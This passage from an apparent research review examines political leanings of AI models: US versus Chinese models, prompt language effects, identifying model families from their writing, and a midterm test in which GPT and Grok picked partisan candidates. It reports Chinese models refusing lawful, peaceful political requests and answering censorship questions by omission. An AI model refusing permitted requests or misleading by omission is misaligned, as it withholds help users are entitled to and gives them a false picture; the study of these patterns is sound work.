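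Models from the same country differed too. Among US models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The Anthropic and OpenAI models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. That grouping doesn't match the more recent tests, in which Gemini usually gave both sides and Grok's positions differed from Claude's and GPT's. The families may have changed since these 2024 models, or describing people may bring out different leanings than writing about policies does.

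Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with central planning. Qwen was also closer to the United States and Europe, while Wenxiaoyan was closer to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba wants to compete internationally.

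The method has a weakness because each model rated its own descriptions. If one model rates "activist" as praise and another rates it as neutral, their ratings will differ even if their descriptions are identical. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the differences may be small in any single answer (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

### Separating language from origin

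Researchers have to test every combination of prompt language and the country where a model was built to separate their effects. Lim and Röttger (2026) did this in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* with two US models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3). They took 30 China-related issues from US news and 30 US-related issues from Chinese news. They put each issue into 100 IssueBench templates with three framings, in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model.

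Each model's score is the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones. The table shows the average score of the two models from each country.

| Issues | US models, English | US models, Chinese | Chinese models, English | Chinese models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-related | −25.0 | +1.4 | −16.2 | +25.7 |
| US-related | +7.4 | +13.5 | −5.7 | −14.9 |

On China-related issues, switching from English to Chinese raised the score by 26 points for the US models and by 42 for the Chinese ones. Switching from US to Chinese models raised it less, by 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. On US-related issues, switching languages changed the score by 6 to 9 points, while switching between US and Chinese models changed it by 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese. On both sets of issues, the models from the two countries were further apart in Chinese than in English.

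Lim and Röttger also measured these effects for each issue using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averaged 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. Language mattered most on issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, where GPT-4o-mini's texts were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese. Origin mattered more for US economic policy, US influence in Latin America and the US response to the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

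The figure for origin is nearly three times the gap between the least similar pair of models in the original IssueBench test, although Lim and Röttger used only issues about these two countries. A text that is favourable towards an issue also isn't always favourable to the country concerned. For example, one of the US-related issues is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States.

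The evidence about language is stronger than the evidence about origin. Lim and Röttger gave the same model the same prompt in two languages, so the language must have caused the difference in its answers. They couldn't vary a model's country of origin alone, so their comparison of origins also includes every other difference between the two pairs of models.

### Where Chinese models depart from the others

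DeepSeek's unusual positions are mostly about China. In the test by Alali and colleagues, it took the Chinese government's side on all five China-related questions. No other model did so on minority rights, Xinjiang or the South China Sea. Mistral agreed with DeepSeek about China's artificial islands, and Mistral and Gemini agreed with it about Tibet, but these models gave the opposite answer to at least one rewording of the question.

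DeepSeek agreed with the majority on 18 of the other 19 issues, and it sided with Ukraine on both the war and Crimea. The exception was the Kuril islands, where it and Mistral preferred Russia's claim to Japan's. In the IssueBench tests, too, Qwen differed from the other models mainly on Chinese politics. A broad left-right score would largely miss such a narrow set of positions.

Chinese models also refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than non-Chinese models do. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 such questions, holding 100 separate conversations with most of the models. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 3%.

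The differences in accuracy were less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, but the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was only about 8%. Some answers misled by omission. One Chinese model's response to a question about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

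A refusal doesn't necessarily express a pro-government opinion. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests when the setting was China, 24.0% when it was a foreign democracy and 28.5% when it was an invented place.

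On average across the three settings, these models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. This pattern fits a restriction on political organising better than a simple pro-government lean, which would produce the opposite pattern. Earlier research found that Chinese censorship of social media also targets organising more than criticism.

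Counting only refusals can also understate the restriction. In Chinese, the models often avoided the task without refusing it, for example by referring the user to official channels. Such responses made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

The number of questions can also change the result. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models from 28 developers for refusals specific to topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. A first screen with eight prompts suggested that such refusals were widespread, even among non-Chinese developers. With 32 prompts, they appeared mainly in Chinese models accessed through APIs.

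### From a country to an ideology

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview, but they didn't investigate the causes. Chinese and American developers work under different laws, collect different training text, use a different mix of languages and may want different things from their products. Because all of these differ at once, a gap between the two countries' models isn't enough to tell which difference caused it.

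Chinese law is a plausible cause of the refusals. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must complete a security assessment before they launch many public services. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

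Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller. Weaker technology or different customer preferences are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the larger gap on sensitive questions. The pattern is consistent with legal pressure, but it doesn't show that the law caused the refusals.

Legal pressure can also act on the service instead of the trained model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 20 financial questions through its developer's API but none through an intermediary. Eight of the 20 concerned a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo, and the API's filter apparently blocked them by mistake. Refusals like these are weak evidence of the model's opinions.

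Training text is harder to rule out. Pan and Xu argue that if it were the only cause, refusals would depend mainly on the language of the question, yet the gap between Chinese and other models was much larger than the gap between languages. This argument is incomplete, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. In an experiment reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the effect of extra training on Chinese state media spread to other languages.

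Prompting an American model in Chinese can make it look more like a Chinese model. In blind comparisons by Waight and colleagues, people judged commercial models' Chinese-language answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than their English ones 75.3% of the time. But language doesn't explain everything, because when Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later compared nine current models on his website, solomonmg, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

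The American models tested by Liu and colleagues also treated China as a special case, refusing 22.9% of the political requests set there and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Chinese law probably doesn't explain this difference. The developers may have trained the models to be cautious about activities that could endanger people in China, but the experiment didn't test this.

Qwen and Wenxiaoyan differ although their developers work under the same law, and so do Gemini and Grok. Deliberate design or different training text could explain these differences, and knowing the country where a model was built isn't enough to tell which. Models from the same developer can also disagree. In the test by Alali and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on all 24 issues, but OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini and Grok each differed from GPT-5 on two. DeepSeek differed from GPT-5 on six, five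 of them about China.

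## Identifying a model from what it writes

The comparisons so far measure models' opinions and then look for differences. Attribution researchers instead start with a text and try to identify which model wrote it, using either its style or the opinions it expresses.

### Attribution as a classification task

Researchers give several models the same prompts and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They use most of the labelled answers to train a classifier, a program that guesses which model wrote a text, and test it on the rest. With five models and the same number of answers from each, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy well above that means the answers carry information about their source.

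In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time. To find out what in the answers identified their source, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

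| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Without punctuation and formatting, letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

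Shuffling the words in a text barely affects how well its model can be identified, but shuffling the letters, which destroys the words, removes most of the signal. Much of the signal therefore lies in which words a model uses and how often. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Formatting is also distinctive, partly because Claude used less bold text and fewer headings than the other models.

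The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in meaning, because a Chinese translation contains almost none of the original words. But a translation also keeps the order of the points, the number of examples and the level of detail, and GPT-4o's answers were generally more detailed than Claude's. A one-paragraph summary removes most of this, which may be why accuracy falls so far, to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times the chance rate, so the models probably do differ in what they mention. However, the prompts were general, so the results don't show that this difference extends to disputed issues.

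Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tried to remove more of the style. They used one model from each of eight families and 799 prompts. Their classifier identified the model behind 81.4% of the original answers, against 12.5% by chance. They then had a language model paraphrase every answer, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 55.9%.

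Accuracy also varied with the task. On a set of prompts kept out of training, the classifier identified 95% of the answers to requests for arguments or advice, but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of texts that combined supplied sources. Opinions are most likely to appear in arguments and advice, but these tasks also leave a model free to choose its structure and wording, as do creative writing (88%) and explanations (85%). That freedom may explain the high figure even if the models' opinions don't differ. There were only 40 prompts of each type.

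### Single models and whole families

These experiments used only one model per family, so they can't show whether models in the same family write alike. Sun and colleagues also tested classifiers on pairs of models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 96% to 99.9% of the time for similar-sized models from different developers, but only 63% to 86% of the time for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen models therefore write more like one another than like other developers' models. Modarres and colleagues got similar results for six pairs of Llama models, with accuracies of 61% to 72%.

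Models with shared ancestry can still write differently. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from a smaller model derived from it 99.6% of the time. Models from different developers can also resemble each other. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of a classifier's training data and then showed it Grok-2's answers, the classifier attributed 82.8% of them to GPT-4o. Training on the same data can produce such a resemblance. After two base models from different developers were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

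The most direct test of model families uses almost no text. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for one-word answers to ten trivial requests, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city. Each model answered most requests 15 or 30 times, which gave a distribution of answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave 47.

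Bruckner then assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar distributions. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It worked for 90% of the GPT models, but only 58% of the Claude models and 55% of the Gemini models. Nvidia's Nemotron, which is built on Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, probably because heavy post-training had overwritten the original pattern.

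One-word answers barely differ in sentence structure, formatting or length, so models can evidently be identified by the content of their answers. But the content here is a preference for 42 over 47, not an opinion on a disputed question.

A distinctive pattern doesn't have to come from a developer's decisions. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying models, describes research suggesting that even models trained on identical data can be told apart, because training involves randomness.

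### Whether opinions give a model away

Families also differ in what they write about when given no subject. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, prompted 16 open-weight models from four families with openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. They left out the chat template, the hidden markers that identify the text as a conversation, because with it the output was mostly questions about what the user wanted.

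More than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1% of its texts, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen and 1.9% for Llama. These are differences in topic rather than opinion, since a model that often writes about religion may defend it, criticise it or just quote scripture.

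For *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026), several models analysed 55 political statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Dietrich removed the models' names from the texts and trained a small classifier to sort them into five classes: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral and other. On 24 new statements, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.

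Because those statements were new, the classifier couldn't have just memorised each model's verdict on issues such as the minimum wage. A general political lean could still have helped, but Dietrich describes the signal as stylistic. For example, GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost everywhere. That phrase isn't purely stylistic, though, since using it also means not endorsing the statement.

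Something specific to each statement may also have helped the classifier. With about 220 training texts, F1 was 0.941 if those texts included other analyses of the same statements and 0.866 if they didn't. The advantage could come from familiar verdicts or from repeated wording, and it almost disappeared with twice as many training texts. Dietrich didn't separate the models' positions from their prose, so the study can't show how much the positions contributed.

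The clearest attempt to separate models' preferences from their writing style is *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026). It analysed answers about shopping and company reputations from five systems: GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. A classifier given only the first 800 characters of each answer identified the system 97.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always guessing the most common system.

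Hiding the brand names lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points, to 97.7%. A classifier that saw just 24 statistics, mostly about formatting, was right 95.8% of the time. Identifying the systems therefore didn't require knowing what they recommended. Their recommendations could still be informative, but they can't improve accuracy much when style alone makes it nearly perfect.

Żatuchin also combined the answers into 50 profiles, one for each system in a particular situation, such as gifts for a husband or brands in financial technology. Each profile had 12 numbers, including how many brands an answer named, how often the top brand appeared and how positive the tone was. The important test was whether a classifier trained on one subject could tell GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Flash on another, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

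After training on ten profiles about leading brands in an industry, the classifier got all 22 gift profiles wrong. When trained on the gift profiles, it got four of the ten brand profiles right. But training on single answers about one subject and testing on single answers about the other gave an average accuracy of 89.9%.

The number of brands each model named probably explains the failure. Gemini named 8.4 brands per gift answer and GPT-5.2 named 0.9, but on industries GPT-5.2 named more, 3.9 to Gemini's 3.0. An output limit cut off 83% of Gemini's industry answers, but GPT-5.2 still named more brands among the complete answers. The profiles are an imperfect measure of opinions because they mostly record how many brands a model names and how evenly it spreads its mentions, not which brands it prefers. Still, they show that a pattern that separates two models on one subject can lead to the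 wrong identification on another.

Style doesn't always transfer either. When web search was on and many of the prompts asked for sources, the classifier recognised none of 120 Grok answers. These may have come from a different version of Grok.

### A test that uses only stances

To test whether opinions alone identify a family, researchers would have to give the classifier only the models' positions. Suppose they ask 20 models, five versions from each of four developers, about 100 disputed issues. They convert each answer into a number from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly in favour) and discard the text. Then they train the classifier on 19 of the models and have it guess who developed the 20th.

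Repeating this for every model gives a score out of 20. Random guessing would get about five right and, if the guesses were independent, nine or more only about 4% of the time. Asking more questions would measure each model's positions more precisely, but there would still be only 20 models to classify. To test whether a signature survives updates, the researchers would train only on older versions and test on the newest.

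Identifying a family from its opinions on new issues is harder. A classifier can't predict a family's view of burqa bans just from its opposition to adopting the euro. The researchers would need to describe every issue in common terms, such as which parties support a proposal and whether it restricts individual freedom. The classifier could then learn that a family tends to be conservative on immigration but not on welfare, and apply this to proposals outside its training data. Success on new issues would show that families have a broader outlook, whereas success on familiar ones would only show steady positions on particular questions.

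Several precautions would be necessary:

- Whoever converts the answers into numbers shouldn't know which model wrote them. A language model doing this job might recognise the style, so the researchers could have the answers paraphrased first or use fixed answer options.
- Each issue needs two opposite versions, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out.
- The researchers should repeat the analysis without neutral answers and refusals. Otherwise the classifier might recognise a family by how often it avoids taking sides.

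No published study appears to have tested whether a classifier can identify a model from its stances. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of controversial issues, has suitable data. It recorded the stances of nine models, using six neutral prompts and repeating each 15 times. On 26 issues, about a quarter of the total, no two models' stances differed by 10 percentage points or more, so these issues would barely help a classifier tell the models apart.

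Other issues divided the models sharply. Seven models overwhelmingly favoured abolishing the US penny, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured keeping it every time. Claude Opus 4 stood out for often refusing to take a stance even when the prompt asked for one, which the third precaution is meant to address. But nine models are too few to test several families properly.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* comes closest in method. It uses numerical ratings of moral scenes, which contain no prose style, and models from the same provider tended to give similar ratings. However, it didn't try to predict the provider of an unseen model, and it describes its small sample of responses and questions as the greatest threat to its findings. Kriegmair and Wulff's word-rating study made predictions from one scale to another, but for individual models and not about disputes.

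The result would probably depend on the choice of issues. Grok's positions on Swedish policy proposals and DeepSeek's on China were distinctive enough that a classifier might recognise them. It would have little basis for telling models apart on questions where nearly all of them agree.

### How answers can be alike and still identifiable

High attribution accuracy seems to conflict with evidence that models give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and measured how closely the lists matched. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 (1 would mean identical lists). When asked for a metaphor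 about time, most models compared it to a river.

These figures exaggerate the agreement. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a subject, vocabulary and format whatever ideas they express. Answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and those scored only about 0.11.

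The original study's pairs of answers still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Nobody can say whether this is unusual without comparable answers from people, who also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

One of the original measurements shows that different models' answers overlap, but that an answer still tends to be most like others from the same model. Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If each model's answers were completely separate from the others', all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the source made no difference.

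A classifier can tell two models apart from small differences by combining many of them. Suppose both models compare time to a river in four out of five answers, but one uses a certain phrase in 60% of its answers and the other in 40%. A classifier using only that phrase would be right 60% of the time. With 25 independent, equally strong clues, it could follow the majority and be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 clues, about 98%. Real clues overlap, so a classifier would need more of them, but a long answer contains many.

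Modarres and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation. Half of their prompts came from the same collection as Jiang's requests, and their classifier still identified the source of 81% to 84% of the answers to those prompts. For each prompt, they also subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers from each answer's embedding. This removed what the answers had in common and raised the accuracy of the embedding-based classifier from 66.0% to 83.8%.

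The same reasoning applies to opinions. In IssueBench, even the least similar models took nearly the same positions on average. But a classifier might reliably identify a family by combining small differences across 212 issues, even though no user would notice those differences in a single answer.

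## Whether positions hold when the prompt, language or interface changes

Small differences between models can identify a family only if they persist when conditions change. Researchers have tested seven kinds of change, listed here roughly from weakest effect to strongest: repeating the question, rewording it, changing the answer format, changing the language, telling the model about the user's views, switching web search on or off, and moving between the API and the consumer app. No single study covers all seven, so this order comes from comparing studies of different models and could differ for a particular family or subject.

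### Asking again and rewording

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This matters most for a model with no clear view. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that answered the Political Compass Test at random would have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one, which are standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. The economic score varies more because it depends on fewer statements, and each moves the score more than twice as far. Averaging ten runs would reduce the economic score's standard deviation to about 0.6 points.

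Repeating the same prompt can't show whether its wording affects the answers, though. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), an early challenge to political scores for models, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in wording could shift a model's answers to the Political Compass Test. Models also answered differently when they had to pick one of the test's options than when they could respond in free text. A position measured with one prompt might therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

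The audit of 26 models that found steady positions was partly a response to this problem. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave each model three political questionnaires (the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues and 8Values) ten times. They then tested seven of the models with ten differently worded introductions to the questions, adapted from Röttger's study. The table shows how much of the variance in the scores they could attribute to the model and how much to the wording.

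| Scale | Model | Wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Values, economic | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Political Compass, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Political Compass, social | 94.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| SapplyValues, economic | 94.5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| SapplyValues, progressive | 90.1% | 1.7% | 8.2% |

The remainder contains random variation and any tendency of particular models to react to particular wordings. Only that tendency could change the order of the models, and it can't be large.

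This is weaker evidence of stable opinions than it sounds. Sakhawat and colleagues ran the rewording test on only seven of the 26 models. They changed the introductions but kept the statements the same, because they argue that rewriting a standard questionnaire's items makes it invalid. The test therefore can't distinguish an opinion from a consistent habit of answering.

The audit places 96.3% of the models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, so it provides hardly any evidence on whether a centrist or right-leaning model would hold its position equally well. The stable differences are mostly between models that lean the same way by different amounts.

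The models' economic positions carried over from one questionnaire to another. Their economic scores on the Political Compass correlated at 0.92 and 0.91 with those on the other two. Their social scores on the Political Compass correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' authority scale, compared with 0.72 for its cultural progressivism scale, so a model's "libertarian" score may reflect its views on social change more than its views on state power.

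Sakhawat and colleagues then checked whether the scores predicted anything outside the questionnaires. The 26 models labelled the political bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, and the researchers compared the labels with ratings from the news aggregator Ground News. The models' questionnaire positions didn't significantly predict their labelling errors, as they might if left-wing models tended to label centrist articles as right-wing. With so few models, the test could have missed a modest link, and recognising bias is a different task from expressing an opinion.

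Alali and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. By a count of their published results, at least one wording produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (19%). Mistral-7B accounted for 11 of these, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 for one each.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the audit's shares of variance, because a nearly undecided model can switch sides after a tiny change, while a model with a firm view can shift a lot without switching. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave contradictory answers in at least one wording, which suggests they had no firm position on it.

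Alali and colleagues also tested whether a model kept its original stance when they argued against it, presented arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated the question into the languages of the countries involved. The stance stayed the same across all these tests in 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. The other seven models changed theirs on an average of between ten and eleven issues.

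Firmness could be part of a family's signature, but this comparison can't establish that. Grok-3-mini was the only Grok model in the test, and Mistral-7B is a small, old model, so its inconsistency may be due to its size. Some positions were firm in every model. None of the methods changed any model's stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified.

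### Answer format and language

To compare several influences at once, *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 setups that differed in eight respects, including the instructions, the answer format, the order of the options and the language. The analysis divides the variance of a model's score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a setup + variance between the setups' averages

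Suppose a model scores −2 or −4 equally often in one setup, and −5 or −7 equally often in another. The variance within each setup is 1, and the variance between their averages, −3 and −6, is 2.25, so the total variance is 3.25. A researcher who used only the first setup would see a steady, moderately left-wing model and miss more than two thirds of the variation.

Changing the instructions, format or language significantly changed the scores, but most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average. Scores also changed systematically when a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option, which is relevant to chatbots because they normally answer in prose.

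These results are compatible with the audit's, because a change of wording can noticeably shift one model's positions and still account for little of the variance when models differ widely.

A signature can survive a change of format if the change moves all families together. The rerun of The Washington Post's experiment is encouraging because GPT-5.5 remained more one-sided than Claude at every step, even though looser conditions made both less one-sided. On gender questions in OpinionQA, however, a change of format changed the ranking of three small models.

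In the test by Alali and colleagues, translation was the most effective way to change a model's stance. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. For example, the researchers asked about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, and about the war in Ukraine in Ukrainian and Russian. Lim and Röttger found a similar effect on issues related to China.

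A model's answers might differ between languages because it learned different opinions from the text in each, or because it has one general outlook that shifts with the language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* favours the second explanation for the 14 languages it covers, and describes the shifts as drift with no sign of distinct cultural reasoning. But its evidence comes from a general left-right questionnaire, and there is much more reason to expect a model's Greek and Turkish answers to differ on a territorial dispute than on taxes.

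### The user's views and the model's assigned role

Explicitly describing the user can change a model's answers substantially, as in the study that described the asker as a conservative Republican. How much an answer changes probably depends on how certain the model was beforehand.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this effect on factual multiple-choice questions. They told models from three open-weight families that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. The hint multiplied the odds of that answer (the probability that the model picks it divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a roughly constant factor. The effect persisted when the prompt warned that the source was unreliable.

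If a hint triples the odds, its effect on different starting probabilities is:

| Probability before the hint | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

An undecided model therefore shifts much more than one that is nearly certain of its answer. If political opinions work the same way, which Guo and colleagues didn't test, what a user says could change the order of two model families only if one family were more suggestible than the other.

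In ordinary use, a chatbot's knowledge of the user seems to have a much smaller effect than an explicit label. In its test of ChatGPT's memory, the Algorithms+Elections Project had people ask every question twice under each setting, which shows how much answers vary anyway. Personalised and non-personalised answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than pairs of non-personalised answers did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale that two AI judges used. The judges found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. These preliminary results cover only one company's chatbot and don't show whether Claude or Grok adapts more.

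Telling a model to play a political character is a different kind of instruction because it changes whose views the model should express. It also has a much larger effect. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, the character explained about nine tenths of the variance and the model almost none. But models play some characters better than others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, larger models separated the roles more clearly, but most models did not become more authoritarian when told to play someone on the authoritarian left.

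### The midterm test with web search on

The largest change in a family's apparent politics comes from a midterm test of GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 by Convovo, a conversational AI design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo's researchers used the companies' APIs, with each company's own web search switched on.

The researchers named a race in each prompt, such as a state's Senate election, and told the model to pick one candidate without hedging. They didn't list the candidates, so the model had to find them. They asked about each of the 479 races three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model. The counts below come from 林's compilation of the public data.

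| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

The headline figures of 97% and 92% exclude refusals and minor candidates. As a share of all answers, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time. The two models still differed sharply, agreeing on fewer than a tenth of the races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the study.

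GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply picking the likely winner. Parikh said Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican candidate was caught up in a controversy, such as claims of sexual harassment.

The models also searched for different information. GPT more often searched for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democratic candidate. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, posts from X in 41%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for support for leans they already had.

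Grok doesn't always rely on such sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models read when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. Being asked for a single name may have led Grok to voter guides, which recommend candidates, while a general question about the race leads more naturally to news reports.

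A source also doesn't push answers in the same direction everywhere. Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) reports that adding posts from X increased left-leaning recommendations in Miyazaki and Hall's study of the Japanese election. Someone who knew only that Grok searches X couldn't have predicted which way its recommendations would lean.

### The midterm test with web search off

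Convovo later switched search off. In one version of this test, where the prompt also listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races and GPT in 43.

In a pilot with 30 races, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers that a model learns in training, and that Grok's result depends on its search pattern.

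The conclusion about GPT is fairly strong because its preference remained without web access, so web pages can't have supplied it. The preference could still come from instructions that OpenAI adds to API requests, although the study contains no evidence of any. GPT also may not have judged each candidate individually. The prompt listed the parties, so a model could favour the Democrat in every race without knowing anything else about the people running.

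The evidence about Grok is harder to interpret. Without search, it chose a candidate in three of 30 races and picked the Democrat each time. If it had kept its 92% preference for Republicans, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. An equally strong built-in preference is therefore unlikely, but those three races may have been unusual, and Grok's refusals in the other 27 don't show which side it would have taken.

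林 also points out that Convovo changed two things at once. Compared with the main test, this one added a list of candidates and removed web search. A list should make choosing easier, so the loss of search is the more likely reason for Grok's refusals. But the party labels could also have led Grok to treat the question as partisan and answer more cautiously. Convovo also asked the original question without search, which keeps the wording constant, but a model whose training ended before the candidates were known may be unable to name any.

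Even if Grok's preference depends on search, the model may still contribute to it through the queries it writes and the results it uses. Researchers could test this by giving GPT and Grok the same pages about each race. If the two then chose the same candidates, their earlier disagreement would come from what they search for. Any disagreement that remained would come from how they weigh what they read. The hidden tokens in Grok's requests could also contain instructions about what to search for or how to weigh the results.

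### The same companies' apps

The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was significant because most people use the chatbots through the apps, and that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer API and explicitly demanded a recommendation, and said, "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions." Grok's developer didn't respond in time for TechCrunch's article.

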